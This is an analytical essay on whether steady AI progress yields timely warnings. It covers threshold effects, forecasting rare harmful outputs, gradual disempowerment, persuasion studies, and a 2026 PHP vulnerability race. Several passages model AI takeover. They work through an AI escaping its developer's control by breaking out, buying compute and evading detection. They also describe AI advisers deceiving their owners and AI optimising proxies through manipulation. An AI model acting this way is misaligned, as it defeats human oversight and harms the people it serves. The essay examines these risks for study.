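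Smooth growth helps little or not at all with the later steps. Abilities can grow steadily without anyone testing them, and some are hard to test. Pachocki says that current training methods generally improve easily measured capabilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. He adds that as AI surpasses people in more respects, it is becoming harder to know exactly how capable it is.

Whether people notice depends largely on who has the information. Ng's own example is AlphaGo, whose victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised the public even though computer Go had been improving gradually for many years. Reasoning models are a more serious case. Pachocki recalls that OpenAI saw the first convincing results in mid-2023, and that he and a colleague spent that night at the office trying to take in what they meant. About a year later, the University of Bath, whose research team saw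 no evidence of this ability, was telling the public that language models were unlikely to learn complex reasoning.

People who see the same event may disagree about how to respond. OpenAI calls the release of ChatGPT a Rorschach test, because people saw it as a setback for safety or a chance to learn depending on whether they expected sudden or continuous progress. Harms says that developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs, but none blatant enough to make most of them change course. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), thinks the signs are very clear and people are ignoring them. These judgements come from people who were already worried, and a sceptic could reply that developers are right not to be alarmed by small incidents. But this dispute is a problem for the reassuring argument, which depends on people recognising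 a warning when they see one.

Whether people act in time depends on how fast AI improves, and continuous progress can be fast or slow. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* criticizes OpenAI for being unclear about how fast it expects AGI to develop. MacAskill, one of the best-known defenders of gradual progress, expects it to be extremely fast. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years of progress, at current rates, in a single year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade.

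Even if abilities grow smoothly throughout, people can still fail to notice danger or act on it in time. Outcomes can change abruptly at a threshold, harm can build up through steps too small to make anyone act, or people can respond more slowly than the ability grows.

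## How can a steady rise in ability suddenly change what AI can do?

An essay about horses by Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, popularised the idea that steady progress can have sudden results. Engineers improved steam engines for two centuries, Jones writes, but 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for 40 years, yet a grandmaster who expected to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% of them ten years later. Jones also used to answer new colleagues' questions, and within six months of Claude answering some of them, the number Jones received had fallen by 80%.

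Steady improvement can change an outcome quickly in several ways, although the figures for horses and chess are wrong, or at least exaggerated.

### Contests

When two sides compete, the result depends on the difference in their strength. Chess players express strength as an Elo rating. A player who is $d$ points ahead of an opponent has an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, of

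$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Players with equal Elo ratings each score 50% on average. A lead of 100 points raises that to 64%, and a lead of 382 points raises it to 90%. An improvement matters most when the players are close. Gaining 200 points raises a player's average score from 24% to 50% if the player started 200 points behind, but only from 91% to 97% if the player was already 400 points ahead.

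For a grandmaster's score against a chess program to fall from 90% to 10%, the program has to go from 382 Elo points behind to 382 ahead, a gain of about 763. At 50 points a year, that takes 15 years. The rate seems about right, since *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, gives the same one. A swing in ten years would need 76 points a year or a different way of counting wins. For example, if half the games are draws, a grandmaster who wins 90% of the other games has an overall score of only 70%. The program needs to gain 294 points to bring that score down to 30%, which takes about six years at 50 points a year.

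The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated the best programs for decades, and in 2000 it calibrated its ratings with games against people. Here is what the formula gives for an imaginary grandmaster whose rating stays at 2600:

| End of year | Best program's rating | Grandmaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1827 | 99% |
| 1990 | 2138 | 93% |
| 1995 | 2306 | 84% |
| 2000 | 2607 | 49% |
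| 2005 | 2808 | 23% |
| 2010 | 3227 | 3% |
| 2015 | 3334 | 1% |

The grandmaster's score fell from 89% in 1993 to 13% in 2007 and 2% in 2008, so the decline took about 15 years, as the formula predicts. It also began earlier than Jones says. A player would have needed a rating of about 2990 to expect a score of 90% against the best program of 2000, and no human has ever been rated above 2882. In July 2000, the program Deep Junior scored 4½ out of 9 against leading grandmasters in Dortmund. Grandmasters still went from roughly even with the best programs in 2000 to having almost no chance against them in 2010.

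Some of the rapid progress at the end came in 2008, when the top rating rose by about 300 points. This was partly because the association started using faster computers and partly because of a new program, Rybka 3. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* counts the rise as four years of normal progress at once. It found no jump equal to ten or more years of normal progress between 1984 and 2018.

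Whether other AI would overtake people faster depends on how much ability each improvement adds. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* notes that chess programs gain only 30 to 60 points each time their hardware doubles, but a very rough calculation suggests that human brains gain about 300 for each doubling in size. At 300 points, two and a half doublings would produce the whole swing from 90% to 10%. At 30 to 60 points, it would take 13 to 25. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* raises the objection that if extra hardware brought such large gains, developers would probably already be using enormous amounts of it well before AI reached human level.

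Chess is also unusually fair. Both sides start with the same pieces, and the human players in the table get no help. Outside chess, people can use AI to defend themselves, and if their tools improve as fast as an attacker's, $d$ and the outcome stay the same. People also start with most of the money, computers and factories. In chess, extra material can make up for a large difference in skill. In 2008, the grandmaster Vadim Milov lost to Rybka on even terms but narrowly beat it when it started a pawn down. In 2020, David Smerdon beat Komodo, a much stronger program, 5–1 when it played without one of its knights. An advantage like this raises the skill gap at which the stronger player starts to win, and a big enough one may keep that player from ever reaching it, but it doesn't make the shift from losing to winning more gradual.

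### Replacing horses, and checking drafts

Farmers replaced horses when a tractor could do the same work more cheaply, but the change took longer than Jones's figures suggest. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, gives almost 26 million horses and mules on American farms in 1920, 19.1 million in 1930, 7.8 million in 1950 and under 3.4 million in 1958. The number fell 59% between 1930 and 1950, and by 1958 it was still not quite 90% below its 1920 level. The yearly decline was fairly steady, at roughly half a million to 700,000 animals in every decade. The number of tractors grew from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to farm census figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026).

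The decline in farm horses and mules was gradual because farms differed. A 1943 study in the South found that tractors cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half. But a farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco often couldn't afford a tractor and its implements. In 1954, 17% of farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. A farmer might sell his horses in a single season, but other farmers sold theirs decades earlier or later.

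Office workers face a similar choice about AI. Suppose that a task takes a person $H$ minutes, that checking an AI model's attempt takes $V$ minutes, and that the attempt is good enough with probability $p$. If the person redoes the failures by hand, using the model saves time on average when

$$V + (1-p)H < H, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{V}{H}$$

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on realistic tasks from 44 occupations. It also analysed a way of working in which an expert tries the model, reviews the result and does the job alone if the result is unsatisfactory. Drawing on its data, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives 404 minutes for doing a task and 109 for reviewing the model's result. Trying the model therefore saves time on average only if it succeeds more than 27% of the time. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to a human expert's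 39% of the time. If we treat that as its success rate, a task takes about 355 minutes on average, a saving of 12%. With a model that succeeded only 20% of the time, it would take 432 minutes, so the expert would be faster working alone.

The saving grows gradually from zero as the model passes 27%. But people's behaviour can change suddenly at that point, because they go from having no reason to use the model to having some reason to use it for every such task. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the performance of OpenAI's models rose roughly in a straight line, so use could increase suddenly without a jump in ability.

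A second threshold comes when people stop checking. As long as an expert reviews everything, even a perfect model can't make this work more than about 3.6 times faster, by Lijo's calculation. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval said that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but most of that gain is available only to people who skip the review. In Lijo's model, skipping it makes sense when the share of drafts with a serious error falls below

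$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average time needed to find an error, $R$ is the time needed to fix it, and $c$ is the time lost if nobody catches it. With values of 5, 10 and 600 minutes, the threshold is an error rate of about 0.85%. It would be much lower for work where mistakes are very damaging.

If people behaved ideally, this change would be gradual too, because the best amount of checking shrinks steadily as errors become rarer. Lijo tested the prediction with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. The reviewer tended to check everything or nothing, and switched near the break-even point. When Lijo told it that the drafts contained a tenth of their actual number of errors, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. The experiment had no human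 reviewers, but it shows how a reviewer who overestimates reliability can stop checking well before the real reliability justifies it. Testing such a belief takes many checks, since showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85% would require checking 352 drafts and finding no errors.

### Coding agents in 2025 and 2026

Programmers are the best recent example of people crossing the first of these thresholds. Enthusiasts say coding agents went from fairly useful to transforming the job in the nine months between Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Neither model was a new kind of AI. At that year's doubling time of about 135 days, time horizons would have grown roughly fourfold in nine months.

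Experiments also provide some evidence. In early 2025, METR let experienced open-source developers choose their own tasks, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. A second experiment, which began that August, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the newcomers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

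Both later intervals include zero effect, so these figures alone don't prove that AI had begun to save time. The developers' behaviour is stronger evidence. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR also had trouble recruiting people willing to do half their work without AI, though part of this reluctance must be because it had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks and people that AI helped most, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured.

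Within a year, AI seems to have gone from slowing developers down on average to speeding them up, but the change did not come to all work at once. Lijo's reanalysis of the first experiment found that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the 246 tasks. The range is wide because no developer did the same task both with and without AI. AI may therefore have already been saving time on many tasks while it still slowed developers down on average. Most programming had also not yet passed to AI. In early 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote only about 4% of the changes saved to GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

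### Several abilities at once

Some harmful acts require several abilities. To escape its developer's control, for example, an AI system might have to break out of the computers it runs on, pay for other computers, and avoid detection. If each of these three steps succeeds half the time, independently of the others, the whole plan succeeds 12.5% of the time. If each succeeds 90% of the time, the plan succeeds about 73% of the time. Exact-match scores rise steeply for the same reason, since an answer counts as correct only if every token is right.

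The steps may not be independent, since how well a target is guarded could make all of them easy or all of them hard. In the extreme case, where the three steps always succeed or fail together, the plan succeeds as often as any single step, so raising each step's success rate from 50% to 90% also raises the plan's from 50% to 90%. This kind of correlation makes the plan more likely to succeed while abilities are weak, but its success rate then rises less steeply as they improve.

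Abilities can also improve at the same time, which makes the rise steeper. Suppose three independent abilities all go from a 10% success rate to 90% over the same two years. The chance that the plan works then goes from 0.1% to 73%. If two of them had reached 90% before the third began to improve, the chance would rise only from 8% to 73% as the third improved. People would have had time to see the first two abilities mature, and probably some failed attempts. But the third ability would be the only remaining limit on the danger.

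The calculation also assumes a single attempt by an AI acting alone. Someone who can try ten times without getting caught will succeed at least once 74% of the time if each attempt has a 12.5% chance of success. A human accomplice may be able to supply whichever ability the AI lacks. Repeated attempts and human help would both make the danger arrive earlier, while the separate abilities still look unimpressive.

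### Does this make sudden danger likely?

In early 2026, with the recent change in coding agents in mind, some people who worry about AI takeover used these mechanisms to answer MacAskill's argument from gradual progress. They think he confuses an underlying quantity, such as intelligence, with the ability that matters, which is outwitting humanity. An AI that gained one IQ point a day would still go from outwitting people occasionally to doing so reliably in a fairly short period. The dangerous abilities they describe include copying itself to outside computers, designing viruses, persuading people and doing AI research. None of these needs to be far above the best humans' level, and all of them probably depend on general intelligence. They could therefore arrive close together, and an ordinary new model could supply the last missing one.

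The argument is weaker if the abilities appear at different times or in different models, because researchers could then study each one before the combination became dangerous. Its proponents think this would help less than it seems. Nobody is tracking every dangerous ability, and models have become fairly good at bypassing other models' safeguards without being trained to. If one ability lags, the others keep improving, so they will be more advanced when it arrives. AI that is good at AI research could also help develop the missing abilities. Finally, it isn't clear what people would do if they learned that a model was, say, superhumanly persuasive. But the proponents accept that the whole transition could take months or years. MacAskill expects a similar timescale, so the two sides disagree more about how much people could achieve in that time than about speed.

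The weakest part of the argument is the idea of a single point at which AI can outwit humanity. Some people and institutions are much harder to outwit than others, and tasks vary in difficulty, so AI will pass many thresholds at different times. Chess programs, for example, took about 15 years to overtake one grandmaster, but about 49 to get from beginner level to the level of the best human players, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). According to the other AI Impacts page, on "human-level" performance, if many narrow skills each pass through the human range gradually and at different times, combining them probably won't make general ability change much faster.

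This is a good reply for harms such as fraud or break-ins, which have many targets. Criminals will start with the easiest ones, so the harm will begin earlier than an average score suggests, but on a smaller scale and where people can see it. The reply is less reassuring about an attempt to take over, which would have to succeed against the strongest defenders and might happen only once. Weaker targets of varying strength can provide a warning, but they don't make the change from failure to success against the strongest defenders any more gradual.

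The faster AI improves, the less time a warning would give. *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?*, a 2025 forum post, took a time horizon of one working year as the point of danger. That was about a thousand times the horizon of the models then available, so reaching it would have taken about five years at one doubling every six months. The post argued that getting there much sooner would require a huge breakthrough. At the pace of November 2026, with horizons of up to 27 hours doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months.

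## How can many small steps add up to serious harm?

A model whose abilities never change can still do more harm each month, simply because more people use it. Suppose that it gives a harmful response with probability $q$ each time. Over $N$ uses, the expected number of harmful responses is $Nq$, and if the uses are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

If $q$ is one in a million, a developer who tests 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing a harmful response. Ten million uses would produce about ten harmful responses, and the chance of getting none would be about one in 22,000.

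A clean test therefore reveals little about rare failures. If 10,000 prompts produce no harmful response, the developer can be 95% confident only that $q$ is below about three in 10,000, which would still allow about 3,000 harmful responses in ten million uses. That may be acceptable if the harm is a rude reply, but a single set of working instructions for a biological weapon could be a disaster.

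### Forecasting rare failures

A single $q$ is a simplification, because some prompts are much more likely than others to draw out a harmful response. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to forecast failures that a test is too small to show. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response will show the behaviour in question. A model may refuse a prompt in every ordinary test and still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it. PassUntil similarly used repeated attempts to find weak abilities.

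Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. Drawing on extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, Jones and colleagues assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

They estimate the positive constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the logarithm of the worst prompt's elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose that factor is two, and that the worst prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of one in 100 million. The worst in a thousand would have a probability of one in 10,000, the worst in 10,000 a probability of one in 100, and the worst in 100,000 a probability of one in ten. Someone who tried a thousand prompts once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

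To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely several Claude models from 2024 were to reply with a particular harmful sentence. They then used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, as were 86% of those that used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000.

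The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. These were mostly errors about very small probabilities. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence.

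The method extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. Companies' models answer billions of requests a day, and Jones and colleagues lacked the resources to check a forecast at that scale. They also drew their test prompts and later prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when they learn what works. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same branch of statistics to 7,725 queries, using 30% to forecast the risk from the rest, a much shorter extrapolation.

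Heavy use also helps the developer, who can find failures in real conversations that no practical test would have revealed. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during use to see how close a model is to a failure. This works well if the first few failures do little harm.

### Getting what is easy to measure

Harm can also build up from uses of AI that each look like a success, which makes it harder to recognise than a harmful reply. Christiano (2019) describes in *What failure looks like* how such harm could become a "slow-rolling catastrophe".

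AI is good at pursuing goals that people can measure over short periods, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that work. But the measurable goal is often only a stand-in for the real one. For example, a police force can aim to reduce reported crime when what people want is less crime. At first the two fall together. As AI gets better at lowering reports, it may find that discouraging complaints works better than preventing crime. Similarly, companies that aim for profit may end up manipulating their customers and regulators.

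Christiano expects people to notice these problems for a while and fix them by choosing better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complex for people to fix without AI, and that AI also needs a measurable goal. Investors still own companies and officials still hold office, but they can no longer tell whether their decisions have the effects they intend. Because people are also getting richer, well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something is. Some countries may slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily.

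In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that in his median outcome people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also accepted that his story was misleading about time, because the drift could look brief to an onlooker. Even a gradual catastrophe, then, may not leave people decades to respond. The researcher Carl Shulman thought that a partial loss of control would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulative social media feeds, and if they had lost the power to do that, they would end up losing control almost completely.

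### Damage and repair

Small harms add up only if people don't undo them fast enough. As an illustration, suppose that AI adds $d$ points of damage to a society each month, and that people repair a fraction $r$ of the existing damage. The total levels off at

$$D = \frac{d}{r}$$

Suppose each month adds one point of damage and people repair 10% of the total. Damage then never exceeds 10 points. If people repair only 2% a month, it can approach 50, and if they stop repairing it, it grows without limit. Much of the disagreement about accumulating harm is therefore about whether AI would weaken people's ability to repair it.

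*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that small disruptions from AI could add up to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. Most writing on the subject describes what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

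Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have recovered from the same attack. The collapse comes quickly, like the threshold effects in chess and office work, but it follows damage that built up gradually.

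Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But they also recovered, so the pandemic is evidence that damage can be repaired as well as that it can spread. The 2040 scenario shows how a collapse could happen, but gives little reason to think that so many things would get worse for so long without people fixing any of them.

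### Does persuasion accumulate?

Christiano's and Kasirzadeh's stories both involve manipulation, and there is now some evidence on whether its effects build up. AI can be persuasive in a single conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But a survey experiment ensures that the persuasive conversation takes place, and in ordinary life it may not.

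Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

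The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects amounted to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The interval for the 1-point estimate was −1.6 to 3.7, so the true shift on that question could be zero.

One reason was that the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about economics. More exposure didn't seem to strengthen the effect, either. The third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings to raise the subject had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect growing.

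Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade people would risk losing more users.

Part of the gap between 1 and 21 points may be due to timing, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. The covert effect was larger among people whose chatbot had a chance to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, but at 0.099 standard deviations it was still less than a third of the open effect. If the influence fades within days, that is a reason to expect it to accumulate less.

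Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their chatbot restrained and studied only one issue. They relied on instructions to the model, whereas a determined company could train it to persuade. They add that even a small effect could matter in a close election. A real 1-point shift among 100 million voters would change a million votes. Still, the result is good evidence that repeated small doses of persuasion don't automatically add up to a large effect.

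### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain in more detail how harm could accumulate even without covert persuasion or an AI that seeks power. They argue that governments, economies and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, complain and choose what to buy. They think it may matter more that these institutions cannot work without people.

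Companies need workers, and those workers spend their wages, which gives other companies a reason to make what people want. In early 2025, Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of the US economy at about 60%, a level that had been stable for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them a reason to educate their populations and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs security forces, whose members can refuse orders. Ideas spread through people, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

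AI could gradually end the dependence of companies and governments on people. A company replaces some of its staff because AI is cheaper, and its competitors have to do the same or lose business. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved on to others, but AI that can do nearly all intellectual work would leave few tasks to move to. As wages shrink relative to the economy, production follows people's wishes less closely. The government then gets more of its revenue from AI companies' profits and less from people's wages, so it has less to gain from a healthy and educated population. If it also automates the police and the army, it no longer has to worry that officers and soldiers will refuse to act against protesters.

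None of these steps needs a jump in ability. Each AI system may also do exactly what its owner asks, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems is not enough.

Their main real-world comparison is with rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. Such governments have less reason to respond to their citizens, and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes, though Norway still needs their work.

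Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another can just move the problem. If the government taxes AI profits and shares them out, people keep their incomes but depend on a government that no longer needs them. Meanwhile, AI companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Voting, striking and protesting are among the main ways people repair social harm, so in this account repair slows as the damage grows.

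### Could people stop it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for including feedback that makes harm worse but not feedback that would slow or reverse it. He thinks this treats people as onlookers, when history suggests that they resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, the American film and television writers' union went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Countries also differ in their laws and politics, so they are unlikely to follow the same path.

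This is a good argument against treating disempowerment as inevitable. But Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the writers had leverage because the studios needed them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people can resist most effectively at the start, when the harm is hardest to see. They also think people might notice the problem and still fail to coordinate, because any country or company that held back would lose ground to the others. Jedlička's alternative is not especially comforting either, since he thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict.

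Another objection is that people would keep their legal power as owners and voters. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work but are well looked after in many democracies, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people might stay wealthy by owning shares or receiving payments from the state, but doubt that they would stay influential. They cite Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

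The example shows that owning property doesn't guarantee influence, but the aristocrats lost power to other people. For humanity to lose power, the owners of AI would have to lose control too. Kulveit and colleagues think competition could cause this, because owners who supervise their AI closely would lose out to those who let it decide. Yet an owner who delegates decisions may still be able to take back control. Christiano's investors cannot, but only because their AI advisers deceive them. If AI reliably does what its owners want, the argument is stronger for most people losing power to a few than for everyone losing it to machines.

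The thesis is also hard to test. It predicts rapid growth and rising living standards in the early stages, as do people who expect AI to go well. Kasirzadeh faces a similar complaint about her accumulative model and replies that its complexity is an advantage, because it is more realistic and helps people decide what to monitor. That may be so, but this reply doesn't identify which observations would count against the model.

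Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. These would show how much people rely on AI, but not whether they are losing influence, since a company could delegate more decisions to AI and serve its customers better. A more direct test would compare places where labour's share of income has fallen by different amounts. The central claim would look weak if governments remained just as responsive to their citizens where that share had fallen furthest. Evidence that governments there had become less responsive would support the claim, but by then their citizens would already have lost some of their power to respond.

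## What if growth is steady but faster than the response to it?

People who have lost none of their power to respond can still respond too slowly. Suppose that someone notices a worrying ability in a new model, that safeguards will take $L$ months to put in place, and that the ability doubles every $T$ months. Starting from $A_0$, it reaches $A_0 \times 2^{t/T}$ after $t$ months. By the time the safeguards are ready, it has grown by a factor of

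$$\frac{A(L)}{A_0} = 2^{L/T}$$

| Months until safeguards are ready | Growth if ability doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 24 | 11 times | 102 times |

METR's time horizons have historically doubled every seven months, but METR's estimate from November 2026 is that they double every 3.6 months. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over any given delay, so a year's delay now allows much more growth than it used to. People used to have seven months to respond before time horizons doubled, and now they have less than four.

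"Ability" here means the time horizon, because the formula only works for a quantity that doubles at regular intervals, and few measures do. A benchmark score can't double once it is above 50%, and doubling an Elo rating is meaningless. The formula gives how far out of date the safeguards will be, but not how much harm will follow, since a model with ten times the horizon is not ten times as dangerous. If an attack requires far more skill than the model has even after the growth, little has changed. But if the skill required is between what the model had before the growth and what it has after, the model has gone from harmless to dangerous while people were still working on the safeguards.

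Neither $T$ nor $L$ is fixed. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on computation, but growth had not slowed by November. The delay is also longer if nobody notices the ability at first. RAND's trial of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks took almost a year, and if building safeguards then took another year, the total delay would be about 24 months. Developers can leave a safety margin so that work on safeguards starts early, or hold back new models until the safeguards are ready, though their competitors may not. The formula is too pessimistic where the defence uses AI that improves as fast as the threat.

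### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Computer security is a good place to look for such a race, because attackers and defenders both use AI and both leave records of when they acted. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that security researchers found two critical flaws in PHP during audits with OpenAI and Google models. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, and the flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. They affected every version from 5.4, released in 2012, to the latest.

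The PHP team released its fixes at about 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but word of the flaws had already leaked. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the security company's honeypots, decoy servers meant to attract attacks, received the first apparent attempt to use the flaws about 16 hours before the fixes. Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) says Amazon later found an attempt on its own decoys from 17 October. Defenders had no official fix for those four days. Someone suggested turning off a setting that tracks uploads, but one of PHP's core developers replied that only upgrading would help. Some organisations took their sites offline until they could upgrade.

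According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation by 26 October, although many people had expected attackers to take over huge numbers of websites. One laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, and the busiest hour so far had been on the morning of 26 October. A researcher at Perplexity had by then watched attackers gain control of his decoy server 35 times, but he had set it up to be unusually easy to attack. The security firm Palo Alto Networks had linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws, then withdrawn the claim.

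The main reason seems to be that an attack that works on one server often fails on another with different settings. Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr said that the whole industry had spent a week using AI to work on the problem, and that reliable, indiscriminate attacks were still not happening. But by 25 October the security company Trail of Bits had an exploit that its chief executive said worked on servers with ordinary settings, though the company had not released it. Fast patching and sites going offline probably helped too. Some break-ins may also not have been discovered or reported yet.

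In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. This is hard to settle because a quick response and a false alarm both end with few victims.

AI hardly improved during the emergency. In the five days after the fixes came out, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have grown by about 3%. Attackers and defenders had the same tools, and defenders had a few days' head start on anyone who needed an exploit as good as Trail of Bits'. AI's improvement matters more for the sites that didn't update. The PHP team issued new releases only for version 8.2 and later. It also corrected the source code for some older versions, but the owners of very old sites may have to rebuild them. One security executive expected people to find new ways of using the flaws for many months. An owner who takes a year to upgrade will face attackers whose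 AI tools have ten times the time horizon they had in October.

### Continuous but fast

The table assumes that the doubling time stays the same, but AI may shorten it by helping to build better AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software that trains AI, and the more capable models that result find further improvements. With enough computers, a developer can run many copies of an AI researcher day and night. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and testing ideas takes computing power, which AI can't produce by thinking alone.

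Which of these effects is stronger matters little at first but a great deal later. Suppose the time horizon takes 3.6 months to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After a year, the horizon has grown 14-fold, compared with tenfold at a constant pace and eightfold if each doubling takes 10% longer. After two years, it has grown about 1,400-fold, 100-fold and 40-fold respectively. The first case has no sudden jump, but over a two-year delay the horizon grows almost 14 times as much as the simple formula predicts. That acceleration can't continue indefinitely, because the horizon would become infinite after three years.

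Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) is the best-known account of how progress could be continuous and still very fast. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it to make money and speed up research. He therefore expects the world to change a great deal before the most powerful systems arrive. He calls this a slow takeoff, which he defines as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

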